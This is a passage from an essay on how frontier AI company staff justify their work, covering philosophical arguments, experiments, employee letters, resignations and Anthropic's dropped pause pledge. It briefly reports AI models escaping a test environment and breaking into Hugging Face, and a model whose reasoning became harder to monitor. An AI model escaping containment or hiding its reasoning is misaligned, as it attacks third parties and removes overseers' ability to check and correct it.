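Amodei says that a company can pull others upwards to some extent even when it is not in the lead, and he explicitly denies that a race to the top means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Some defenders of fast releases assume instead that a careful company must win. If Amodei is right, a company that slips from first to third loses only part of its influence, and an employee who says that a delay would ruin the mission is exaggerating.

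Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead to keep to its mission. If so, the company has survived several sacrifices of the kind that a hurried release team might call too damaging. But this doesn't mean it would survive the next one, particularly if competitors are now closer.

The need for revenue can also undermine the claim that a careful developer makes things better. If the careful company keeps up with its rivals by accepting the same contracts and cutting its tests to the same length, it speeds up the race as much as they do without being any more careful. Someone who defends a launch with the worse-rival argument should therefore be able to say what her company still does differently, beyond having founders with good intentions.

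### George's job and the bandits' beans

Philosophers discussed this kind of justification long before anyone applied it to AI. Bernard Williams (1973), in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, imagined George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health who cannot find work and has a family to support. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research more enthusiastically.

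The colleague makes two separate claims. The first is that the laboratory will exist even if George refuses the job. The second is that George would make things better by taking it, because he would work less zealously than the other man. The first claim, if true, removes one reason for refusing but gives George no reason to accept. The second gives him a moral reason to accept, but it requires evidence about how he and the other man would behave.

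Staff at AI companies can slide from claiming that someone else would do their job to claiming that they improve things by doing it. An engineer who says "They would have hired someone else" has not shown that she does any good. If her replacement would have done the same work, joining the company achieves no more than refusing would. To show that she improves things, she has to name something she does that her replacement would not, such as insisting on a test that others would skip.

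She also differs from George in an important way. He would help by being a less productive weapons researcher, whereas AI companies hire people who are very good at their jobs. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that someone who gets an offer would probably do the work better than the next candidate, which makes things worse if the work is harmful.

Williams complained that a utilitarian, who judges actions only by how much good they do overall, would find it obvious that George should take the job, and would treat his convictions as just one more item in the calculation. Williams thought that people are especially responsible for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others will do if they refuse. On this view, an engineer has a reason to stay out of building superintelligence even if her absence makes no one safer, but only if she believes the work is wrong. Critics of Williams can reply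 that if George's refusal leads to more deadly weapons, he is putting his own integrity ahead of other people's safety.

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, examined the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 hungry bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. Each bandit eats one villager's lunch. The bandits feel guilty afterwards, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager this time, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a tiny share of a large harm still matters.

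The same reasoning applies to a large company. Suppose, using invented figures, that its work adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, and that its 5,000 employees contribute equally. Each employee's share of the added risk is only 0.0004 of a percentage point, but across 8 billion people that amounts to 32,000 expected deaths. If the company instead reduced the risk by the same amount, each employee could claim an equally large share of the benefit. Working at a large company is therefore no excuse for ignoring whether it does good or harm.

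Glover argued that a person who judges actions by their results has less reason to refuse if somebody else would certainly cause the same harm. But he warned against overlooking side effects, including the example that a refusal sets for others.

### What people do when someone else might act

Economists have tested how people behave when their refusal may achieve nothing. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) asked participants to choose between receiving money and saving a mouse's life. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake, and all eight mice died if at least one member chose the money. Participants were significantly more likely to choose the money in groups than alone.

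A person in a group had a real reason to doubt that refusing would help. Suppose each of the other seven has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the money (an invented figure). The chance that none of them does is

0.6⁷ ≈ 0.028

so someone who gives up the money has less than a 3 per cent chance of saving the eight mice, which is equivalent to saving about a fifth of one mouse. Deciding alone, she would be certain to save one. Someone who cared only about results could therefore change her choice without deceiving herself. But if everybody reasons this way, the mice die, and each person can say that the others would have killed them.

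Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, studied what they call the replacement excuse, that somebody else will do it if I don't. They tested whether people were more likely to take a selfish action when another participant could take it if they declined. People were more likely to do so, but only where no social norm already marked the action as immoral.

This finding matters for AI because people disagree about whether it is wrong to build the most capable models. Most people would probably reject "someone else would have done it" from an engineer who falsified a safety report, but they might accept it from one who trained a larger model. It also suggests that a professional norm could make the excuse less attractive, though someone would first have to persuade the profession to adopt one.

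Both experiments tested whether people behave worse when refusal may change nothing. Neither included a less careful replacement for participants who refused, so they did not test what people do when taking part might reduce the harm. An employee who argues that a worse rival would build it anyway can describe her choice as a good deed, which may make it easier to accept than the choices in these experiments.

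### A number that nobody can measure

A simple calculation shows how much a careful company has to achieve to justify entering the race. Suppose that its entry adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by making everyone go faster. With probability q, it also spreads better safety practices, which remove 3 points. (All the figures in this calculation are invented.) The expected change in risk, in percentage points, is

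2 − 3q

Entry reduces the risk only if 3q is greater than 2, so q has to exceed two thirds.

| Probability that better practices spread (q) | Expected change in risk | Verdict on entering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.5 points | Harmful |
| 0.60 | +0.2 points | Harmful |
| 0.70 | −0.1 points | Helpful |
| 0.80 | −0.4 points | Helpful |

Two well-informed people could easily disagree about whether q is 0.6 or 0.7, and the other figures are just as uncertain. If entry adds only 1 point of risk through speed, q has to exceed only one third. If it adds 3 points, the company does not reduce the risk even if it is certain to spread better practices.

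Researchers can't measure q directly, because they can observe only the history in which the company exists. Internal documents might still show that a competitor adopted a safeguard because Anthropic had, or that it brought forward a launch because Anthropic was about to release a model. Independent tests could show whether the safeguard works. Researchers could use such findings to rule out some extreme estimates, but not to tell whether q is 0.6 or 0.7.

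This makes motivated reasoning easy on both sides. An employee who owns shares might raise her estimate of q from 0.62 to 0.70 and so conclude that the company is helpful rather than harmful. A critic with a reputation to protect could just as easily lower his estimate by the same amount and reach the opposite conclusion.

The calculation so far compares entering the race with doing nothing, but the founders of a careful company could have worked on something else. If they could have reduced the risk by 0.2 points through independent research or policy work, entry would be the better choice only if 3q − 2 exceeded 0.2, which requires q to be above about 0.73.

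The answer may also change after the company has entered the race, because much of the harm from extra speed may already have happened and closing down would not undo it. If staying adds only another 0.5 points of risk and the possible benefit is still 3, staying reduces the risk when q is more than one sixth. Somebody could therefore consistently think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that it would also be a mistake to close it now. This is awkward for critics who want the company to shut, but it should also worry its supporters, because the founders of any reckless company could use the same reasoning once the damage was done.

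### Whether to take a job at a frontier company

A person deciding whether to accept a job has to estimate her own effect as well as the company's. Some critics advise people who care about safety to refuse any job at a frontier company. They argue that pressure to produce better models eventually changes what employees work on and believe, and that most safety research done there makes further scaling easier or more respectable. Ellen applies this even to technical safety roles, arguing that researchers may make discoveries that help build more capable products, that managers can reassign them, and that their presence helps a company look responsible when it recruits, lobbies and sells.

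In a reply to Ellen, a staff member at 80,000 Hours rejected the claim that safety research at these companies does more harm than good. He thought a job at one of them could be the best career step for some people, even outside safety. The organisation's guide is more cautious about most roles. It recommends some work on safety, governance and security, but says the great majority of jobs mainly help the company to succeed and speed up AI. As a rule of thumb, it advises against work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards AI that would transform society, though it allows exceptions.

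A commenter on Ellen's post applied the worse-rival argument to individuals. If a safety-minded person declines a job, the commenter argued, "someone less qualified will" take it and will probably care less about safety. The commenter extended this to people who make models more capable, because colleagues can easily dismiss a warning from the safety department but may listen to a worried engineer. The argument is fairly persuasive for a safety role, where both skill and concern are useful. It is much less persuasive for an engineer who makes models more capable, because she might speed up the work every day but have a chance to stop something dangerous only once in several years.

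Carlsmith also answers the objection that people who want to restrain AI companies should work outside them. He thinks companies can help bring about restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting suitable regulation, and that employees can encourage them to do so. He is less comfortable with how many safety researchers already work at Anthropic, because concentrating them in one company could make them think alike and discourage them from criticising it. He accepts that he adds to this problem by joining.

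Ellen thinks it is a mistake to treat each job offer as a separate decision, and argues that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these companies, a whole community would learn that it might have to restrict the companies' work. That could create the kind of norm that made the replacement excuse less attractive in Bartling and Özdemir's experiment. Ending the recommendations could also leave the companies with fewer employees who would object to a dangerous launch. Which effect is larger depends partly on how often such employees change what a company does.

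## How frontier company staff explain staying, objecting and leaving

Before starting at Anthropic, Carlsmith publicly explained why he was joining, which few people do. Most of what outsiders know about how other frontier company staff see their work comes from reporters the companies let in, letters employees sign, and people who explain why they resigned.

### Who gets heard

A company that invites a reporter decides what to show them, and employees who speak on the record know that their managers will read the article. A public letter attracts people who agree with its wording and are not afraid to sign it, but those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been cautious or simply been away. People who publish essays about resigning are usually unhappy with the company, while someone who leaves for a better offer from a competitor has little reason to write one.

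Staff leaving OpenAI also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Vox reported in 2024 that the company had been making them promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The silence of people who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they were content.

Reporters who approach staff without the company's help can reach people who are less happy with it. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises a 2025 *Atlantic* article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives. According to the article, Altman seemed to be trying to get round safety processes shortly before the board removed him in 2023, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told three board members that Altman should not "have the finger on the button for AGI". A journalist investigating a power struggle will look for people who saw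 it, and many of them will have taken sides, so even with this many interviews, the share of critics among the interviewees is poor evidence of the share in the company.

Surveys of AI researchers avoid this problem, though they are not specifically about frontier companies. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), more than 4,000 researchers answered an open question about what worried them most, and only 3 per cent put existential risks first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts. The typical machine learning researcher in that survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The two results can both be right, because a researcher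 who thinks extinction is 5 per cent likely may still worry more about surveillance or fraud.

Frontier company employees who name extinction as their main worry are unusual among AI researchers. A survey of the whole profession can't show whether hiring, colleagues' influence or better information explains the difference. An anonymous survey inside a frontier company could help explain it, and would also reach people who neither sign letters nor resign.

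### Reporters inside Anthropic

In *What Is Claude?*, a *New Yorker* article from February 2026, Lewis-Kraus describes how little of Anthropic a visitor can see. Outsiders could enter only two of the company's ten floors, and someone escorted him even to the bathroom. He could report what employees told him and how they behaved in the lunchroom, but he was poorly placed to watch a team choose a launch date.

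The employees Lewis-Kraus describes seem to have been enjoying themselves. They had put Claude in charge of a small shop in a lunchroom fridge, then asked it for broadswords and methamphetamine, talked it into discounts and bought so many tungsten cubes that the cubes appeared on almost every desk. He writes that everyone gossiped about Claude, the way staff at other technology companies gossip about the executives.

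Enjoying the work is a reason to stay that needs no moral argument, and it is rarely part of a company's stated mission. It also gives staff a personal stake in staying, because an engineer who expects to be bored anywhere else stands to lose interesting work as well as her shares if she concludes that she ought to leave.

Lewis-Kraus is sceptical but friendly about the company's account of itself. Daniela Amodei has said that none of the founders wanted to start a company. He thinks one can believe her and still find the claim a little silly now that investors value the business at $350 billion. The founders' reluctance, if genuine, is evidence about why they started the company, but it can't explain why 5,000 people stay today.

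Lewis-Kraus also wrote that, with very few exceptions, he had found that the people he met had integrity. One reader, a textbook author who said that AI developers had taken their books without permission, quoted the remark back to him and asked when writers would get to tell their side. Honest people can work for a company that treats strangers badly, so the objection doesn't show that Lewis-Kraus misjudged anybody. But a reporter who spends months with a company's staff learns much more about them than about the people their work affects.

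When Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* visited Anthropic in 2023, he asked Dario Amodei why a company so afraid of AI was building it. Amodei gave a version of the worse-rival argument. He also gave a technical reason, that the discoveries that make models dangerous often make them safer too. For example, Anthropic was training Claude to follow a written list of principles, and a model needs strong language ability to identify when its output breaks one of them.

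Roose found the technical reason more convincing than the worse-rival argument, which depended on Anthropic's motives staying pure as competition increased. He also found that not all of the founders feared the technology. In 2023, one founder justified the work despite the danger, but another, Ben Mann, told Roose that he was "not too concerned" because the company understood what could go wrong and had built many protections.

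### A letter asking for the means to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month, staff from the main frontier companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

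*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the list of 1,134 signatories, made on the day it appeared. The list included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The Anthropic signatories amount to about a tenth of the staff the company had by November. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. Yet 267 signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, withheld their names, even though some of the most senior people in the industry were named at the top.

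Signing was probably harder at some companies than at others. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her chief executive, while a Meta engineer was asking for the means to slow something that Zuckerberg, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, wants to pursue at full speed. People who go against their employer may feel more need to explain themselves, which may be why 14 of Meta's 62 signers (23 per cent) added a public comment, compared with 22 of Anthropic's 533 (4 per cent).

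Of the 70 signers who left comments, about 20 blamed a race or competitive pressure between companies, countries or both. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone. Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer, thought competition made all the laboratories "minimize their work on catastrophic risks". These signers accept the premise of the worse-rival argument, that others would carry on, but they treat it as a problem to solve and not only as a reason to continue.

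At least 15 others wanted the option of slowing down without necessarily using it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of training Anthropic's models, wrote that the models were doing more of that work every month and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down.

Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that safety teams already had to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and would eventually face problems that took longer to solve. Some signers objected to companies deciding such matters at all. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation because she thought the risks were too serious for voluntary promises.

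At least eight people signed with reservations. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, feared that many slowdown proposals would concentrate power. Dylan Moore of OpenAI did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors advanced. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI could do more harm than good if governments improvised it in a crisis, so he wanted it planned in advance.

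A policy expert who had talked to many signers told Nolan that they did not want a pause. That understates some signers' views. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, and Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw nothing to lose from slowing down together. The statement's wording let Clyde and Hadfield both sign it even though they disagreed about whether progress was already too fast.

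The letter is fairly good evidence that many signers are sincerely concerned. Hundreds of people publicly supported finding a way to restrain their rivals as well as themselves, which meets the test that Carlsmith's position suggests. Jeff Klingner of Google thought that staff in different laboratories, and in China, could coordinate only once each knew that the others also wanted to slow down. The letter may have helped, since anyone who had worried in private could now read the names of several hundred colleagues who had signed it.

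But the signers gave nothing up. They asked a government to act, and an engineer could sign and keep making models more capable. Doing both is consistent if she thinks only a joint slowdown would help. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went a little further and wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. If signers later pressed their own managers to do this, it would be stronger evidence of commitment than a signature.

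Only one commenter, Swante Scholz of Google, plainly said that his own employer was adding to the danger. He wrote that he worried the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Most of the others wrote about "the race", "the labs" or "the industry". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, was describing the AI industry when she called building systems smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

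This pattern could be diffusion of responsibility. It could also come from the subject, because people commenting on a letter about coordination will naturally write about everyone at once. For the same reason, it would be unfair to read much into the commenters not discussing resignation.

### People who left and said why

Some employees resigned, including Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, who left in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes a letter he sent to colleagues and then posted online, in which he warned that the world was in peril and said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". According to Tech Brew (2026), he had also felt pressure to set aside what matters most, and planned to become "invisible" and study poetry.

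Sharma left Anthropic for poetry, which was unlikely to make him rich, so he had little obvious reason to exaggerate. But he didn't say which values had been compromised or which decision had troubled him. His letter is some evidence that a senior safety researcher felt a gap between the company's principles and its conduct, but outsiders can't judge from it how wide the gap was or whether his colleagues had a good answer to his concerns.

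Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI the same week, objected more specifically to the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but she expected it to abandon such promises as advertising revenue grew. Her argument is about incentives, so it could be right even if everyone at OpenAI now intends to keep the promises. Outsiders can also check her prediction over time, unlike Sharma's complaint.

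People who leave do not always condemn the company. Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI amid a dispute about its work with the Pentagon, but according to Gizmodo she wrote that she deeply respected Altman and the team and was proud of what they had built.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted much more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. In the parts of his post that Nolan quotes, he said that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were trying to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

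If Coxon is right, OpenAI's problem is closer to inattention or denial, whereas Anthropic's staff see the danger and justify accepting it. Better information about the danger might therefore change minds at OpenAI, but changing minds at Anthropic would take information about rivals or an agreement with them. But his account is one person's impression of thousands of people, most of whom he can't have met.

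Coxon had also signed the July letter, and he left about six weeks later. New evidence seems to have influenced his decision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had investigated the Hugging Face attack. In Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, Coxon called METR's findings a moment of shock. He resigned days after reading them.

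NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity vested, which makes his criticism more credible but doesn't show that he is right about the danger. He may also have gained from speaking out, even if he didn't plan to, because his warning reached lawmakers and made him well known.

### Blaming the culture

David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. He had spent three and a half years there, helped to draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities, and led the writing of its safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI's culture was broken. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that the company began from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arose, and that humility did not come naturally to people who had succeeded through extreme confidence.

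Robinson's argument doesn't depend on anyone being greedy or acting in bad faith. If a company hires people who have always succeeded by being confident, and fixing faults after release has worked with every earlier model, they can sincerely believe that it will work with the next. Someone who owns no shares could believe this, and so could staff who take safety seriously, since they would expect to deal with a danger when they met it.

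Robinson mainly objects to iterative deployment, because it leaves OpenAI to strengthen safeguards only as problems emerge. The Indian Express gives his view in its headline, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wants frontier companies to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. The comparison is helpful but slightly awkward, because nuclear engineers and airlines learned much of what they know from accidents that killed thousands of people, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) points out. Robinson is asking AI companies to apply those lessons without having similar accidents first, which may be possible for ordinary procedures but is harder for faults that only advanced AI has.

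OpenAI replied that it did not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It had just done both. Formosa Deportiva reports that in the week of Robinson's essay, the company dropped the release of a new model after its own researchers raised concerns. This counts against any claim that optimism always overrides such concerns at OpenAI. But the company was also responding to several public incidents, so the decision is weaker evidence of how it behaves without outside scrutiny.

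Robinson said that he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but that its speed made this nearly impossible. Claims of powerlessness need checking against what the person asked for and whom they asked, and Robinson's work on the safety reports gave him some influence. He may well have tried everything he could. But people who have decided to leave have a reason to believe that staying was hopeless, and those who stay have a similar incentive to think they are needed.

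California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, criticised the same culture more harshly when he sued OpenAI in November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI said he had singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found. No court has tested the allegations, and Bonta's description of the culture is a prosecutor's argument rather than the result of fieldwork. If the case continues, it could produce internal messages from before the attack, which would be better evidence of what staff thought at the time than essays they wrote after leaving.

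### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Balesni and Korbak had led a paper on reading a model's "chain of thought", the notes that many models write while working out an answer. They wanted developers to preserve these notes because people can use them to see what a model is doing. Over the summer, Balesni had campaigned inside OpenAI for companies to agree not to build models that reason without readable notes.

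In early September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, of passing the information on, and asked several employees to unlock their personal phones. They found that some researchers had talked to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with messages set to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the site.

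| Matter in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear rules on sensitive information, more than once | They put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests and worked with outsiders |
| Contact with Greenblatt | The company had not approved Signal for such conversations | Balesni had permission to speak to him and removed company secrets; Korbak's job was to work with the outside investigators |
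| Disappearing messages | One reason, but not the only one | A normal security precaution in Silicon Valley |
| An executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | Wang was told it was why she was dismissed, though she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier |
| Future safety work | The company agrees with their recommendations and will keep working with outside evaluators | Colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders |

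Chan (2026) writes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI told reporters it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". The company has accused the three fired researchers of a pattern of misconduct but has not publicly given details, and the researchers say they received no written explanation either. OpenAI may have legal reasons to say little about former employees, but outsiders cannot check its account without details.

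A company can have an honest reason for keeping the design of its models secret. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff almost the same access as its own employees, but told employees not to share model architectures with METR. So OpenAI's rules are not obviously an excuse, even if the company used them as one here.

The July letter is evidence that OpenAI did not dismiss the researchers merely for wanting AI to slow down. Wang signed it, but so did OpenAI's chief scientist and, by the researchers' own count, nearly 400 of their colleagues, and OpenAI did not dismiss most of them. The researchers say the company punished them for how closely they worked with outsiders who could criticise it. Korbak had argued internally that METR was getting too little access to the evidence about the Hugging Face attack.

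OpenAI's treatment of the other people it questioned about the leak could help test this. The researchers' account would be much more plausible if some of those people had used disappearing messages with outsiders, had not campaigned on safety, and had kept their jobs. Evidence that OpenAI had dismissed salespeople for similar breaches would make the company's account much more plausible. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* cites as a precedent OpenAI's 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. That case does not help much, because he was also a researcher and also said that what he had shared was harmless.

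Both sides may be sincere. A manager tired of the researchers' objections might judge a breach by them more severely than the same breach by someone she liked. People who lose their jobs have a strong reason to believe that it was for a principle and not for carelessness. Balesni first called the grounds for his dismissal a pretext. After the *Journal* published its account, he said that part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation, with some paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes this remark and Wang's worry that employees will now be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on.

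If she is right, the dismissals have also made other evidence less reliable. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports an internal memo in which a research leader assured staff that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Whether staff keep speaking freely will depend on whether they believe the memo. An outsider who hears fewer complaints from OpenAI next year won't know whether the company has become safer or its employees more cautious.

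### Whether candour can be a justification

Evan Hubinger, a former colleague of Coxon's who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's warning by saying that he was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on course to find one. Samuel Marks, another former colleague who leads a different safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were more worried than junior ones, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

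Simple denial does not explain these statements. Senior staff generally own more shares, so if equity made people ignore danger, they should be the least worried. Marks is reporting an impression, and many senior people joined Anthropic early because they were already worried, so seniority may not be the cause of their worry. But he and Hubinger talked openly about extinction while Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public, which people in denial would be unlikely to do.

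Staff who give frank estimates of the risk could still be avoiding other bad news, for example that their own company makes the danger worse. An employee might think, to use invented figures, that there is a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe with her company in the race and a 14 per cent chance without it. She can consistently be frightened and stay. If the second figure were 11 per cent, the company would be adding to the risk and she would need some other reason to stay, but her public estimate would still be 12 per cent. A frank figure like Hubinger's doesn't show whether the speaker thinks Anthropic is helping, which is the belief that a wish to stay could most easily influence.

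Candour can itself make staying easier. An employee who admits the worst may feel that she has proved her honesty, and then trust her own judgement too much when a launch is in dispute. Listeners may also trust candid employees too much. By the end of his 2023 visit to Anthropic, Roose found the company's anxiety strangely reassuring. His reaction is understandable, since a worried company is more likely than a complacent one to look for faults, but the worry may not change what the company releases or when.

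An employee who has warned the public may also feel that the decision now belongs to someone else. She is partly right, because governments can restrain all the companies at once and she can't. But the public can do little with a warning that AI might kill everyone unless it also learns which tests a model failed and who decided to go ahead. Repeating the warning may also weaken its effect on her. A 10 per cent chance of extinction shocks a newcomer, but after two years of hearing it over lunch, she might repeat it calmly.

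Some such warnings may help sales, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful, and cynics suspect that they are advertising. An anonymous Anthropic employee who signed the July letter complained that politicians still wondered whether the capabilities were only marketing. But Hubinger and Marks told outsiders things that their employer's critics could use, which would be unusual in advertising. Hubinger admitted that the company has no plan for superintelligence, and Marks said that researchers can only "nudge" models towards better behaviour.

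It would be worse if staff believed all this and said nothing, because nobody outside the company could then act on what they know. But admitting a danger becomes a problem when it replaces deciding what to do about it. A member of the invented release team might say that the new model could contribute to a catastrophe, then vote to launch it after two weeks of testing. Her colleagues should not call her a hypocrite for that alone, but they could ask what test results would have made her vote against the launch. If she has no answer, admitting the danger has not affected how she votes.

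## Company decisions in which principle and revenue conflicted

Outsiders rarely learn why an employee voted for a launch, but they can compare what a company promised with what it did when keeping that promise became expensive. Five recent cases allow this comparison: Anthropic's pledge to pause, its search for investment in the Gulf, military contracts at three companies, advertising in ChatGPT, and the training pauses of 2026.

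If executives changed course because the evidence changed, they should be able to say what they learned, and new evidence should sometimes lead them to give up money. If they were rationalising, their new reasons should appear when the old principle starts to cost money, and the decision should stand even if those reasons stop being true. Executives may also break a principle for money while still believing in it, and admit that they did.

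### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, of September 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes non-binding safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

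When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. Longer laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time these studies finished. Anthropic also said that the federal government had done little about AI safety and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone.

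The announcement never uses the word "pause", but Anthropic told Business Insider, in a statement quoted by Firstpost, that it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause or delay new models. It cited "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its own policy, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger thresholds within two years. People inside the company understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models severely enough to have a similar effect. He did not think Anthropic should do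 either on its own.

The timing fits the rationalisation account, because Anthropic gave up the pledge shortly before it expected to have to keep it. But Karnofsky also says that a demanding but achievable rule in the policy had worked well in practice. To satisfy it, many departments had cooperated to stop people from tricking models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which he thinks would not have happened otherwise. He says the rules that looked impossible to satisfy had made risk assessment worse. Concluding that a model had crossed the next threshold would in effect have meant calling for a halt, so employees had a reason to conclude that it had not.

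This is a disadvantage of strict pledges, but dropping the pledge has one too. Staff can now admit that a model is dangerous and still release it if they judge that the benefits are worth the danger, and that judgement is at least as easy to distort as a test result.

Anthropic gained the freedom to keep training while its business was growing fast. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. A pause in training would not have stopped those sales immediately, but customers could have moved to competitors' newer models. Shareholders also gained. One commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that others had written long replies without mentioning that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei stood to become very rich. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.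 His stake is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the biological tests were inconclusive.

Another commenter said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large revisions and had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Work he published before joining the company discusses letting companies suspend such commitments if a less careful rival gets close to building more capable models. He has therefore been fairly consistent, but that does not answer the complaint about what his colleagues told people. A third commenter, who had defended the old policy, said it had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, even though the company might later change the policy. The critic answered that a commitment one can change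 at any time is not a commitment.

Some employees had said they trusted Anthropic because of the pledge. If that was their real reason, losing the pledge should have made them less confident in the company, unless they had found an equally good reason to trust it. Few seem to have left. Those who stayed may have had several good reasons from the start, or the pledge may have mattered less to them than they said.

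### A longer record of changed commitments

Critics of Anthropic see the lost pledge as the latest in a series. They point to three earlier changes to the same policy.

| When | Earlier commitment | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| After October 2023 | To manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training | Later versions left this out |
| October 2024 | To define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below | Anthropic dropped the commitment and acknowledged this only in a later version |
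| May 2025 | To protect advanced models against theft, including by employees | A week before releasing the first model to need this protection, Anthropic excluded employees with access to systems that process the model's weights |

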